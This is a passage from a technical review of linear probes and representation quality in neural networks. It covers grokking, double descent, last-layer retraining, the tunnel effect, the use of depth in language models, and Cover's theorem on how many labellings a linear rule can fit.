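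Alignment compares the features of every pair of examples, and is high when their inner products are large within a class and small or negative between classes. Dividing by the overall size of the features removes the effect of scale. Under simplifying assumptions, including squared loss and a readout that starts from zero, high alignment means that the loss of a new readout trained on the frozen features would initially fall quickly. When some training labels are wrong, researchers can compute alignment separately for the wrong labels and the true ones.

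The probe's settings affect all comparisons with the readout. Chou and colleagues fit each probe for 200 steps with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1.0. Stopping after 200 steps probably limits memorisation at least as much as the strong weight decay, which they credit with preventing it. At this learning rate, the decay shrinks the weights by only 0.1% per step, or 18% over the whole fit. Stopping this early may also leave the probe short of the best linear rule, so the true gap between features and readout could be larger than measured.

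### Critical dimension

Critical dimension measures how robustly the features separate the classes. A linear rule can still separate the classes after a random projection of the features to fewer dimensions if enough dimensions remain, but the classes overlap if very few do. The critical dimension is roughly the number of dimensions at which a linear rule succeeds half the time. A low value means that many directions separate the classes at once, and a high value means that separating them requires a more specific set of directions.

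Formally, let p(n) be the probability that the classes remain linearly separable after a random projection to n dimensions. For features with N dimensions,

N_crit = (1 − p(1)) + (1 − p(2)) + … + (1 − p(N)).

If separation always fails below ten dimensions and always succeeds from ten upwards, the sum is 9. Chou and colleagues compare classes two at a time, using 30 random examples from each. A theorem Thomas Cover published in 1965 implies that 60 randomly scattered points with random labels are separable half the time in 30 dimensions. Features with no useful structure should therefore give a value near 30.

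Critical dimension can change when the accuracy of the best probe doesn't. In the earlier rotation example, the best linear rule separated two round clouds with 97.7% accuracy. Stretching or squeezing both clouds along the boundary, from their original standard deviation of 1, leaves that accuracy unchanged. The spread does affect rules that point in other directions. This is the accuracy of a rule that uses only one direction, 45 degrees away from the best one:

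| Standard deviation along the boundary | Best rule | Rule at 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 1 | 97.7% | 92.1% |
| 10 | 97.7% | 57.9% |

A readout learns its rule from a limited number of examples, so it is more likely to learn a poor one in the last case. Critical dimension also stays the same when every feature is multiplied by the same factor, so it is a useful check on a probe whose score might depend on scale.

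### Is learning absent before grokking?

In grokking, a network reaches almost perfect training accuracy while its test accuracy stays near chance. Test accuracy rises only much later, often abruptly. Kumar and colleagues proposed one explanation in 2023, in which the network's features stay nearly fixed while the readout fits the training data, and test accuracy rises after the features begin to change. On a strict version of this account, critical dimension should stay level until grokking begins and then drop.

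Chou and colleagues tested this by training a simple feedforward network and a transformer on each of three artificial tasks. The first is to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. The second is to combine two permutations of five objects. The third is to find the sign of the product of three particular entries in a list of 40 values, each 1 or -1, without being told which entries matter.

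In all six combinations, critical dimension was already falling before grokking began. Roughly 20% to 80% of the total fall on training data, and 5% to 50% of the fall on test data, came before that point. The starting point is set early (for the first two tasks, when test accuracy passes 5% of its eventual maximum), so a late threshold can't explain the result. The strict version of the older account looks wrong for these networks, because the features were improving while test accuracy did not reflect it.

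The test data figures don't rule out a weaker version, though. Where only about 5% of the fall came before grokking, nearly all the improvement on new inputs happened during or after it. These shares also don't show how fast the change was, since a very slow improvement can add up over a long wait. The transformer on the third task clearly grokked in only one of three runs, so that result is less secure than the others.

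The readout seems to explain much of the delay. Before grokking, the features aligned much better with the labels on training data than on test data. This gap was typically largest after training accuracy reached its maximum and before grokking began, then shrank towards zero. It was much smaller in comparison networks that didn't grok, but most of these had more training data, which would narrow the gap by itself. The addition transformer is the cleanest case because both versions had 3,797 training examples.

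### Delayed learning caused by the training recipe

Delayed generalisation can also result from training that first makes the features worse. Chou and colleagues re-examined an example of grokking on MNIST from *Omnigrok* (2022), which uses only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images and multiplies the initial weights by more than four. They multiplied the weights by six. Before test accuracy began to rise, the network's gap between training and test accuracy was much larger than the probe's. Over the same period, the probe's accuracy fell and critical dimension rose.

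The readout was therefore overfitting while the features were getting worse. Changes in activation size alone can't explain the rise in critical dimension. The probe's decline also distinguishes this case from the three artificial tasks, where the features improved throughout.

With a more standard recipe, the delay and the warning signs disappeared. But the comparison changed several settings at once. The initial weights went from six times their usual size to normal, the training set grew from 1,000 images to 10,000, and the number of passes through the data fell from 200,000 to 1,000. The unusual recipe as a whole therefore caused the pattern, but we can't tell from this comparison whether large weights would have been enough without the shortage of data. Changing one setting at a time would answer that.

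Chou and colleagues also point out that the network finished with only about 80% test accuracy, while a support vector machine, a standard linear or kernel classifier, can reach nearly 98%. They don't say how many training images were used to reach 98%. That score is typical for the full 60,000 images, and a support vector machine trained on 1,000 would probably score noticeably lower. Much of the 18-point difference may come from the amount of data, so the comparison is poor evidence that the recipe prevents learning.

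### Epoch-wise double descent

An epoch is one pass through the training data. In epoch-wise double descent, test performance improves, worsens and then improves again over a single training run, while the training loss keeps falling. Researchers usually produce this by giving some training examples wrong labels. Chou and colleagues trained an 18-layer image network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs, with 0%, 10% or 20% of the labels wrong.

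When the network was trained with corrupted labels, the probe predicted the true labels more accurately than the network did, for both training and test images. While test accuracy was falling, probe accuracy levelled off, critical dimension rose and alignment with the true labels dropped. As test accuracy recovered, alignment was higher for the corrupted training labels than for the true ones. None of this happened when all the labels were correct. Chou and colleagues conclude that the features first deteriorate and that the wrong labels then dominate the updates to the readout.

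The evidence for deterioration is a little weaker here than in the MNIST case, because the probe's accuracy only levelled off, and by the paper's definition degrading features should make it fall. Part of the gap between probe and readout also comes directly from the wrong labels. If 20% of the labels are wrong, a network that memorises them all can agree with the true labels on only 80% of its training images. A probe that can't memorise as much will agree with the true labels more often, even if the readout is fitting its assigned labels as intended.

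Chou and colleagues probe only the final layer, so they can't tell which earlier layers made the features worse. A per-layer probe curve at the same checkpoints might show whether the decline began near the input or only in the last few layers.

### Retraining the last layer

If a fault lies in the readout, replacing the readout should repair the network. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) tested this on networks that had learned shortcuts. One of its datasets, Waterbirds, requires a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Only 240 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land or a landbird on water, so a network can do well in training by relying mostly on the background.

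Kirichenko and colleagues kept all the earlier layers fixed, discarded the readout and fitted a new one to held-out images in which every combination of bird and background was equally common. The new readout is in effect a linear probe, except that they then used it to make the network's predictions. They applied the method to four datasets and measured accuracy on the group with the worst results, such as waterbirds on land:

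| Dataset | Original readout, worst group | New readout, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| CelebA (blond or not, in photographs of celebrities) | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI (whether one sentence contradicts another) | 65.9% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments (toxic or neutral online comments) | 55.6% | 70.1% |

Average accuracy fell slightly, for example from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds, because the background is a useful clue for most images. The improvement in the worst groups shows that the features already contained much of the information that the original readout had not used.

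The Waterbirds network had already trained on ImageNet, so it may have learned to recognise birds there. Kirichenko and colleagues avoid this problem by training smaller networks from scratch. Each image had a simple digit at the top and a harder picture at the bottom, which determined the correct label. When the digit perfectly predicted the label during training, the networks misclassified every image in the worst group of mismatched pairs. A probe could still identify the bottom picture with high accuracy when it was a digit or an item of clothing, but was less accurate when it was a car or truck. The same prediction failure can therefore come from a readout that doesn't use a feature or from activations that represent the feature poorly.

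This diagnosis depends on which data the probe is fitted to. A probe fitted to the original Waterbirds training images could reduce its loss by relying on backgrounds, just as the original readout did, and might show no gap. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reusing the training data gave significantly worse results than using held-out data. Chou and colleagues fit their probes to the same training examples as the network, so their probes are better suited to finding a badly fitted readout than a shortcut that works throughout the training set.

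Retraining the readout also can't fix everything. Kirichenko and colleagues tried to make an ImageNet network rely more on shape and less on texture. On images where the two conflict, a new readout raised the share of decisions based on shape from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training a whole network on images without their normal textures gave 81.4%. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert tested the method on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) and found that it can improve the worst group's accuracy but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

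### Temporary falls in accuracy

A training-time curve can dip even when nothing has gone wrong. In *The Accuracy Well*, Gusev, Golikov and Yarotsky (2026) trained networks from very small initial weights. In many of them, accuracy on both training and test data rose quickly, fell sharply and recovered much later. Accuracy first rose while the loss had barely changed, and it usually reached its low point when the loss began to fall noticeably. For one simple artificial task, they prove that accuracy can rise to 100%, fall to 0% and return to 100% in the limit of vanishing initial weights.

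The dip may occur because the network's predictions temporarily depend on too few patterns. In a network with one hidden layer, the effective number of hidden units contributing to the class scores fell near the bottom of the dip, and the network predicted a narrower variety of classes. Larger initial weights usually removed the dip, but in Chou and colleagues' MNIST example the initial weights were too large, so it is worth checking whether they are too small or too large.

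Gusev and colleagues measured the networks' own accuracy and didn't use probes. A refitted probe's accuracy might also dip, or it might hold steady. If it held steady, a temporary gap would open between the probe and the readout, and a researcher who stopped training too soon could mistake that gap for a lasting fault in the readout.

### Patterns, explanations and tests

Several of these curves have harmless explanations, and in most cases one further experiment can distinguish them from a real fault.

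| Curve pattern | Fault it suggests | Innocent explanation | Test that would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores near chance through a bypassed run of layers, with good scores after it | Dead segment | The activations are too small for the probe's penalty or number of steps | Standardise and refit, then freeze the segment at random weights, train the rest and compare accuracy |
| Scores worsen from the first layer in both shallow and deep networks | An operation that doesn't suit the data, such as mixing unlike neighbours | The probe receives fewer numbers from hidden layers than from the input | Give every probe the same number of inputs, then change the operation and retrain |
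| Scores worsen in a deep network but not in a shallow one | Too much depth | The deep network needs more training | Train it for longer and try depths in between |
| The network loses far more accuracy than the probe from training to test data | Readout overfitting | The probe has learned too little to overfit | Check that the probe also has higher test accuracy |
| The probe beats the readout on test data | Readout worse than the features allow | The probe had cleaner labels, or the network is in a temporary dip | Fit the probe to the readout's own training labels and continue training |
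| Probe accuracy falls over training | Degrading features | The activations changed scale, an online probe lagged behind, or small initial weights caused a dip | Refit on standardised activations, measure critical dimension and vary the initial weights |
| Features align better with a misleading label than with the true one | Training follows a spurious signal | The two labels mostly agree, so the difference is unreliable | Measure alignment on examples where the labels differ, then retrain without the misleading signal |
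| A probe fitted to balanced data succeeds on a group where the network fails | Readout relies on a shortcut | The probe learned the task itself, from features that were there before training | Fit the same probe to the network's starting weights |

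## Does a flat stretch mean that those layers do nothing?

In the bypassed half of Alain and Bengio's 128-layer network, probe scores stayed flat because no useful signal got through. A curve can also go flat at a high score. In many image classifiers, the probes come close to the network's final accuracy well before the last layer, and later layers hardly change the score. Those layers can still change the activations in ways that the network's readout depends on, even though a shorter network sometimes trains just as well.

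### Unproductive layers and image size

Richter, Byttner and colleagues (2021), in *Size Matters*, call such layers unproductive and trace them to a mismatch between the network and the size of its images. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, whose photographs are 32 pixels wide, and then trained it again on enlarged copies. Enlarging a photograph adds no information, but it changed both the accuracy and the depth curve:

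| Image width | Test accuracy | Layers where probe scores clearly improve |
|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels | 84.64% | First two thirds |
| 224 pixels | 92.79% | Spread through the network |
| 1,024 pixels | 86.77% | Second half |

Their explanation involves the receptive field, the width of the patch of the original image that can affect one output of a layer. A convolutional layer computes each output from a small window of the previous layer, so the receptive field starts small and grows with depth:

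r_l = r_{l−1} + (k_l − 1) × s₁ × … × s_{l−1}, with r₀ = 1.

Here k_l is the width of the layer's window, and each s is a stride, the distance an earlier layer's window moves between outputs. (The paper prints k − 2, but its statement that the first layer's receptive field equals its window width requires k − 1.)

VGG-16 stacks its layers without skip connections. Its convolutions use windows 3 wide, and occasional pooling layers halve the grid's width. The receptive fields of its first seven convolutional layers are 3, 5, 10, 14, 24, 32 and 40 pixels, so the seventh is the first to exceed the width of a CIFAR-10 image. From the eighth layer on, the network can only recombine information that some earlier outputs have already drawn from the whole image. Richter and colleagues call the eighth layer the border layer, and the probe curve levels off at about that point. They found the same in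 the other VGG networks they trained on CIFAR-10.

To test whether the curve depended on the size of the image or of the object in it, they placed each photograph at a random position on a black canvas 160 pixels wide. The resulting curve resembled the one for 32-pixel images. Enlarging the photograph itself to 160 pixels gave a very different curve, so the curve depends on the size of the features that distinguish the classes.

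Skip connections weaken the pattern because they carry information from smaller receptive fields to later layers. The probes on ResNet-18 kept improving after the border layer, but the network's accuracy on 32-pixel images was still only 84.61%. Reducing the downsampling in its first layers cut the final receptive field from 413 pixels to 109, raised accuracy to 91.95% and removed the flat tail. The flat stretch was a sign of a real design fault, but the receptive field may not be the only cause, since less downsampling also preserves a finer grid of activations throughout the network.

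Even the unproductive layers of VGG-16 changed the representation. Richter and colleagues fitted separate probes to each position in a layer's grid. At the border layer, only the probes at the four central positions matched the whole network's accuracy. The outer positions improved over the following layers, and by the last layer every position did about as well as the average of all of them. The ordinary probes did not show this change because they received 16 regions of the grid as separate inputs and could give the central ones more weight. The network's readout receives only the average over the grid, so it benefits when the outer positions improve.

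### The tunnel effect

Receptive fields can't explain every flat stretch. In a fully connected network, every unit in the first layer already receives the whole image, and Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, found long flat stretches there too. They divide a trained classifier into an extractor, where probe accuracy rises, and a tunnel, where it hardly changes. The tunnel begins where a probe reaches 95% of the network's final accuracy, or 98% by a stricter definition:

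| Network | Layers | Dataset | Layer reaching 95% | Layer reaching 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 13 | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 5 |
| VGG-19 | 19 | CIFAR-10 | 7 | 7 |
| VGG-19 | 19 | CIFAR-100 | 8 | 8 |
| ResNet-34 | 34 | CIFAR-10 | 20 | 29 |
| ResNet-34 | 34 | CIFAR-100 | 29 | 30 |

The threshold hardly matters for VGG-19, but for ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 the stricter one moves the start of the tunnel by nine layers. A 95% threshold also leaves room for layers inside the tunnel to improve accuracy substantially. If a network's final accuracy is 94%, the tunnel begins at 89.3%, so the layers inside it can still reduce the error from 10.7% to 6%, removing over 40% of the remaining errors.

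Inside the tunnel, the activations vary along fewer and fewer directions. Masarczyk and colleagues measure this by numerical rank, which counts the directions whose variance is more than a thousandth of the largest. If the variances along four directions are 100, 50, 0.2 and 0.05, the cutoff is 0.1 and the rank is 3. In the fully connected network and VGG-19, the rank fell to about ten, the number of classes in CIFAR-10. A readout needs at most nine directions to tell ten classes apart, because only the differences between its scores matter. Little variation therefore remained beyond what the task required. The rank of ResNet-34 stayed higher and spiked at layer 29.

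In VGG-19, each class's examples also moved closer to their average, and the class averages moved further apart. This would count as continued progress under He and Su's measure, separation fuzziness.

Within the first 75 training steps, the rank of VGG-19's deeper layers collapsed to near the number of classes, before the network could have learned much about those classes. The tunnel therefore starts to form too early to be the result of a fully trained extractor leaving nothing for the later layers to improve.

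In fully connected networks of different depths, the tunnel always began at the fourth layer, so adding depth lengthened the tunnel and left the extractor unchanged. Masarczyk and colleagues also trained shortened versions of VGG-19 from scratch. These did about as well as the original unless they were shorter than its extractor, so the task evidently didn't require the extra layers.

### Resetting and swapping the flat layers

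The trained network may still need those layers. Masarczyk and colleagues noticed that the weights in the tunnel changed much less during training than those in the extractor, so they reset the tunnel's weights to their initial values and left the rest of the network unchanged. Performance "deteriorated significantly", although the paper gives no figure. This result is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that the tunnel compresses the activations "without contributing to the model's performance".

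Training a shorter network shows whether the task requires the extra depth, while resetting layers shows whether the rest of an existing network depends on what those layers learned. VGG-19's readout was trained on the output of its tunnel, and it fails when that output changes.

A refitted probe doesn't reveal this dependence because it can adapt to the change. As noted earlier, a layer that only computes h′ = Ah + a can't raise the best score a linear rule can reach. If the matrix A is invertible, the layer can't lower that score either, because a probe on h′ with weights WA⁻¹ and biases b − WA⁻¹a gives the same outputs as a probe on h with weights W and biases b. Such a layer can rotate, stretch and shift the activations drastically without affecting the probe curve.

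Suppose a single activation has an average of −1 in one class and +1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each. A trained layer multiplies the activation by 3 and adds 6, which moves the averages to 3 and 9, and the readout classifies 97.7% of the examples correctly with a cutoff of 6. If we reset the layer so that it multiplies by 0.5 and adds nothing, the averages become −0.5 and +0.5. Practically every example is now below the readout's cutoff, so its accuracy drops to 50%. A refitted probe has a cutoff of 0 and still scores 97.7%.

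The compression in a real tunnel isn't invertible, but it can also leave a probe's accuracy unchanged if it removes only variation unrelated to the label. It may still help the network, because less variation in irrelevant directions makes a readout more tolerant of errors in its own direction, as in the earlier example of clouds squeezed along the class boundary.

Masarczyk and colleagues also tried swapping tunnels. They trained VGG-19 on five classes of CIFAR-10 and then on the other five, saved the network after each stage, and combined the extractor from one stage with the tunnel from the other. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, repeated the test with ResNet-18 and ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, giving each task 50 classes. They located the tunnel by the original paper's definition. These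 are the accuracies on each task when its extractor was paired with its own tunnel and with the other task's:

| Network and images | First task, own tunnel | First task, other tunnel | Second task, own tunnel | Second task, other tunnel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 92.0% | 92.5% | 93.9% | 93.7% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet-100 at 32 pixels | 64.0% | 37.6% | 68.2% | 23.8% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet-100 at 224 pixels | 74.4% | 54.3% | 78.0% | 46.1% |

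On CIFAR-10, the tunnels from the two stages of training were interchangeable, even though resetting them caused damage. The second stage started from the weights of the first, so the two tunnels probably had similar weights. Swapping them therefore changed the network much less than resetting them to their weights from before any training.

The ImageNet-100 results are the clearest evidence here that a flat stretch can contain learned, task-specific computation. Accuracy fell by 20 to 44 percentage points when the tunnels were exchanged, although the probes had already reached 95% of their final accuracy where the tunnel began. Harun and colleagues changed the architecture, the images and the number of classes together, so we can't tell from their experiment which of these made the tunnels task-specific.

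### Probes for classes from another dataset

The probe curve can be flat across some layers for one set of labels and steep across the same layers for another. Masarczyk and colleagues took networks trained on CIFAR-10 and fitted new probes to ten classes from CIFAR-100, which the networks had not been trained to classify. Accuracy on these classes rose through the extractor, usually peaked at its last layer, and then fell through the tunnel.

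The fall was smallest for STL-10, a set of ImageNet photographs that shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10. This fits the compression account. A network that classifies ten kinds of object can reduce its loss by representing all cars similarly, and a later probe then has trouble distinguishing makes of car. But the network had to keep most of the differences that matter for STL-10, because it needed them to classify CIFAR-10.

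The drop in accuracy measures how much harder the new classes became to separate with a linear rule, and it may overstate how much information was lost. Activations along a direction below the cutoff for numerical rank have a standard deviation less than about 3% of that along the largest direction. A probe might learn to use such a direction with enough training, but Masarczyk and colleagues trained each probe for only 30 passes through the data. Standardising the activations and training the probes to convergence would show how much of the decline remains.

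The tunnel also had a large effect on old classes in their two-task experiment. After VGG-19 had trained on its second five classes, they fitted a new readout for the first five. Its accuracy was 74.4% when attached directly to the extractor and 56.1% with the first task's tunnel in between. Harun and colleagues ran the same test on ImageNet-100 at 32 pixels and found the opposite, with 45.6% without the tunnel and 51.4% with it. Removing the flat layers before reusing a network is therefore not always a good idea.

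### Where the tunnel weakens

Harun and colleagues suspected that the tunnel effect owed a lot to small images and few classes. They trained 64 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, fitted 8,604 probes, and tested each network's activations on eight other datasets. Their main measure is the share of accuracy retained,

r = 100 × a_p / a_m,

where a_m is the probe accuracy at the best layer for the other dataset and a_p is the accuracy at the last layer before the readout. If accuracy peaks at 60% and ends at 45%, the network retains 75%.

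On average over the eight datasets, 39 networks retained less than 80%, which Harun and colleagues call a strong tunnel. Another 21 had weak or medium tunnels, and four had practically none. Several changes to the training or the network made a clear difference:

| Change | Accuracy retained before | Accuracy retained after |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly cropping and flipping the training images | 64.3% | 78.4% |
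| Removing the first two pooling steps from VGG-style networks | 64.9% | 84.4% |
| Increasing VGG-style networks from 11 layers to 17 | 89.2% | 69.4% |

The number of classes affected the tunnel more than the number of images did. With the training set fixed at 10,000 images, increasing the classes from 10 to 100 made the tunnel much weaker, while adding images to a fixed set of 100 classes had a fairly small effect. More classes force a network to preserve more distinctions, some of which also help with unfamiliar objects. The pooling result also fits Richter and colleagues' explanation, because a network with fewer pooling steps has a smaller receptive field at each depth.

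The retained share compares a network only with its own best layer, so a network with poor features throughout can still retain 100%. Harun and colleagues therefore also use a second score, which is high only if probes do well on both the training classes and the new ones. Higher image resolution had a large effect on this score but only a small effect on the retained share.

They also tested eight widely used networks pretrained on the full 1,000-class ImageNet dataset. Only the two versions of ResNet-50 had a tunnel, and it was weak, whereas all the networks trained on CIFAR had one. The strong form of the effect is thus well established for small image datasets, but these results don't justify assuming it in large pretrained models.

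Their data also show that probe accuracy can start falling on other datasets before it levels off on the training classes. In one 17-layer network trained on 32-pixel images, accuracy on the training classes reached 95% of its final value at layer 14, but accuracy on other datasets had been declining since layer 9. A researcher who used only the original labels would have missed the first five layers of the decline.

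### Familiar classes in unfamiliar images

Changing the images while keeping the same classes can also reveal a difference between layers. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, did this by, for example, adding noise or altering how often certain groups appear. They fitted a linear probe to each layer of a frozen network, used separate validation images from the changed distribution to pick the best layer, and compared that layer's probe with one on the last layer before the readout.

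In one setting, the probes were fitted only to the network's original training data, where a misleading feature such as the background often goes with the class. These are the accuracies on the worst group:

| Dataset | Last layer before the readout | Best earlier layer |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 79.4% | 87.1% |
| CelebA | 56.0% | 82.0% |
| MultiCelebA | 20.8% | 46.0% |

With probes fitted to data from the changed distribution, the difference between the last two sets of features on Waterbirds almost disappeared. The second-to-last set scored 94.0% and the last set 93.9%, compared with 86.7% and 79.4% for probes fitted to the original data. Information about the birds was therefore still linearly accessible in the last layer, but a probe fitted to the original images was more likely to pick up the shortcut there. Kirichenko and colleagues' new readouts similarly did worse when fitted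 to the original training data.

Uselis and Oh suggest that the later features are more sensitive to changes in the images. For each group, they compared the average distance between training and test examples with the average distance among training examples. In the rare groups of CelebA and MultiCelebA, the two distances differed most at the last layer. This could explain why a probe that works well on training images transfers badly, but the comparison is correlational.

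The advantage of earlier layers was also smaller in vision transformers. When the probes had plenty of data from the changed distribution, the best earlier layer of a ResNet beat the last one by 16.8 percentage points on a version of MNIST with misleading colours. The gain for a vision transformer was 1.1 points, and on one dataset of noisy images the transformer's last layer was slightly better.

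### The deep layers of language models

Researchers have made similar claims about language models, but mostly from evidence other than probe curves. *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that deeper layers are much less effective than expected in several model families, including Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen. One piece of evidence is that these models often still perform well when deep layers are removed or disturbed. That result concerns the model's output and doesn't imply a flat probe curve.

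Probe results depend on the label, as the contrast between Skean and colleagues' whole-text tasks and He and Su's next-token regressions showed. A probe for a text's topic can improve little across the late layers while those layers continue to prepare the next-token prediction.

Removing layers gives more detail. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, so a researcher can skip a layer by leaving out its addition. This disrupts the network less than resetting a layer of VGG-19, where everything must pass through the randomised weights because there are no skip connections. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped the layers of Llama 3.1 70B one at a time on ten school mathematics problems.

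Skipping a layer in the first half strongly changed what later layers added to the stream. Skipping one in the second half affected later layers much less, but it changed the prediction for the current token about as much as skipping an early layer did. When Csordás and colleagues skipped late layers only at earlier tokens, the predictions for later tokens barely changed. The second half of the model therefore seems to adjust the current prediction without producing intermediate results for later use. Ten problems are a small sample, though, and the model could use these layers differently on other kinds of text.

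They also cite work by Gromov and colleagues, who removed half of a model's layers and found little loss on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, but a larger loss on mathematics. A test that only requires choosing among four answers can miss damage to more demanding computations, much as probe accuracy can miss a change in the activations.

The remaining evidence comes from activations in Llama 3.1 70B, where the size of each layer's contribution relative to the residual stream dropped sharply around the middle and rose again only in the last few layers. Also around the middle, applying the model's readout to intermediate layers began to give predictions that resembled its final ones. This again suggests that the later layers are refining an answer.

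Late layers' contributions might shrink relative to the stream because the stream grows as layers add to it. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) calculates this growth for layers that each add an independent random vector of length 1. The squared lengths add up, so after L layers the stream has a length of about √L. After 64 layers the length is about 8, and the next layer's contribution is only an eighth as long as the stream. In the usual design, pre-layer normalisation, each layer rescales its input before processing it, so its output doesn't automatically grow with the stream. According to *Mix-LN* (2024), a deep layer then comes close to passing its input on unchanged and contributes little to learning.

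Sun and colleagues describe exponential growth in the stream's variance, whereas *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) derives linear growth. Linear growth better explains why the layers' relative contributions shrink. If the stream grew exponentially, by a fixed percentage per layer, each layer would have to add at least that percentage of the stream's length, so late contributions wouldn't be relatively small.

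Sun and colleagues propose dividing the normalised input of layer l by √l, which slows the growth. In *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, they report that models with 130 million to 7 billion parameters train better with this change. That makes the normalisation a plausible cause, although the change could improve training without making the late layers more productive.

Csordás and colleagues also asked whether deeper models carry out new kinds of computation. They trained linear maps to predict the activations at each layer of Qwen 2.5 14B from those at each layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, so the larger model seems to spread similar computations over more layers. But the error measure covers the whole activation vector, and a new computation confined to a few low-variance directions would hardly affect it.

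Csordás and colleagues found no sign that the models used more of their depth on harder mathematics problems or on questions that require several facts in sequence. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about difficulty, and reports that models trained to write out long chains of reasoning don't use a larger share of their layers either. This may reflect how language models are trained more than a limit of transformers. When Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on mathematics alone, the later steps of a calculation did involve deeper layers in the few examples they examined.

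## Can a linear probe learn the task by itself?

Hewitt and Liang compare probes to craftspeople, which raises the possibility that a probe learns its task from the labelled examples and relies little on the network. Even a linear probe can be very flexible, because one layer of a language model often has thousands of activations and the probe can weight each of them separately.

### Counting the labellings a linear rule can fit

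Take N points in d dimensions and give each point one of two labels. There are 2ᴺ ways to do this. Suppose the points are in general position, which means that no d + 1 of them lie on a common hyperplane (in a plane, no three lie on a line). A linear rule with a bias can then reproduce exactly

C(N, d) = 2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d)]

of these labellings. The formula is usually credited to Cover (1964), whose *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* counts the labellings for boundaries through the origin. A bias acts like one extra dimension, as Reed and Marks (1999) explain in *Neural Smithing*, and including it gives the form above.

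For four points in a plane, a linear rule can produce 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. The lecture notes *Linear Separability* give a test for finding the other two. A linear rule can separate two groups of points only if the smallest convex shapes around them don't overlap. If the points are the corners of a quadrilateral, and one pair of opposite corners has one label while the other pair has the other, the diagonals cross and no linear rule can separate the groups, which is the XOR problem from the two-switch example.

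Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the count by adding one point at a time. Each separable labelling of the old points extends to at least one labelling that includes the new point. It extends to two if a separating boundary can pass exactly through the new point, because a tiny shift then puts the point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so

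C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1).

Three points in a plane have 8 linearly separable labellings and three points on a line have 6. Adding these gives 14, the number for four points in a plane.

The share of labellings that a linear rule can fit, C(N, d)/2ᴺ, equals the probability of getting at most d heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. With 1,000 examples and 4,096 activations, that probability is 1, because 999 tosses can't produce more than 4,096 heads. A linear probe can therefore fit all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible labellings, including meaningless ones. The share stays at 100% up to 4,097 examples and falls to one half at 8,194. Most of the fall happens between 8,000 examples, where the share is about 98%, and 8,400, where it is about 1%.

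Real activations needn't be in general position. For instance, no probe can give different labels to two examples with identical activations. But the count shows that a perfect training score can mean very little. Yan's digit probes had about five activations for every example, so they could probably have fitted random digits equally well.

### Fitting old examples and predicting new ones

Cover calls a new point ambiguous if two rules that fit the training set perfectly can put it in different classes. With 1,000 examples in 4,096 dimensions, every new point in general position is ambiguous, so the training labels alone don't determine any prediction.

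Extra data reduces the ambiguity slowly. Cover's formula implies that, among random labellings that a linear rule can fit, about half of new points are still ambiguous with three examples per dimension, and about one in nine with ten. Real probes usually do better because examples of the same class tend to cluster together and fitting procedures tend to place the boundary midway between classes, which Cover's calculation doesn't take into account.

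*Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a close relative of critical dimension as its main measure, rather than a fitted probe. Part of the paper's case for this measure is that it has no training and test split, and that probes can give optimistic results in high-dimensional spaces. That optimism is a good reason to distrust training scores, but held-out scores don't have the same problem. Without held-out examples, the measure can't show whether a particular rule works on new inputs.

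Held-out testing prevents a probe from scoring well by memorising individual examples. But a probe can still benefit from memorising anything that appears in both the training and test sets, such as a word.

### One random label per word

Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure this kind of memorisation. They distinguish a word type, such as "run", from its tokens, which are its individual occurrences in a text. Their main task is to label each token in the Penn Treebank, a collection of annotated English text, with one of 45 parts of speech. The control task uses the same sentences and the same 45 labels, but assigns each word type one label at random. If "run" is assigned "adjective", every occurrence of "run" is labelled an adjective in both the training and test sets.

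The network never learned these labels, so the probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Its best possible score depends on how many test tokens belong to words that also appeared in training. If 95% do, and guessing is right for 10% of the rest, the best possible score is 95.5%.

Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang measured it on the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018 with two layers that take context into account. Their nonlinear probes were small networks with one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units. These are the results for parts of speech, in per cent, with selectivity in percentage points:

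| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| One hidden layer, dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| Two hidden layers, dropout | 97.4 | 94.1 | 3.4 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, restricted | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
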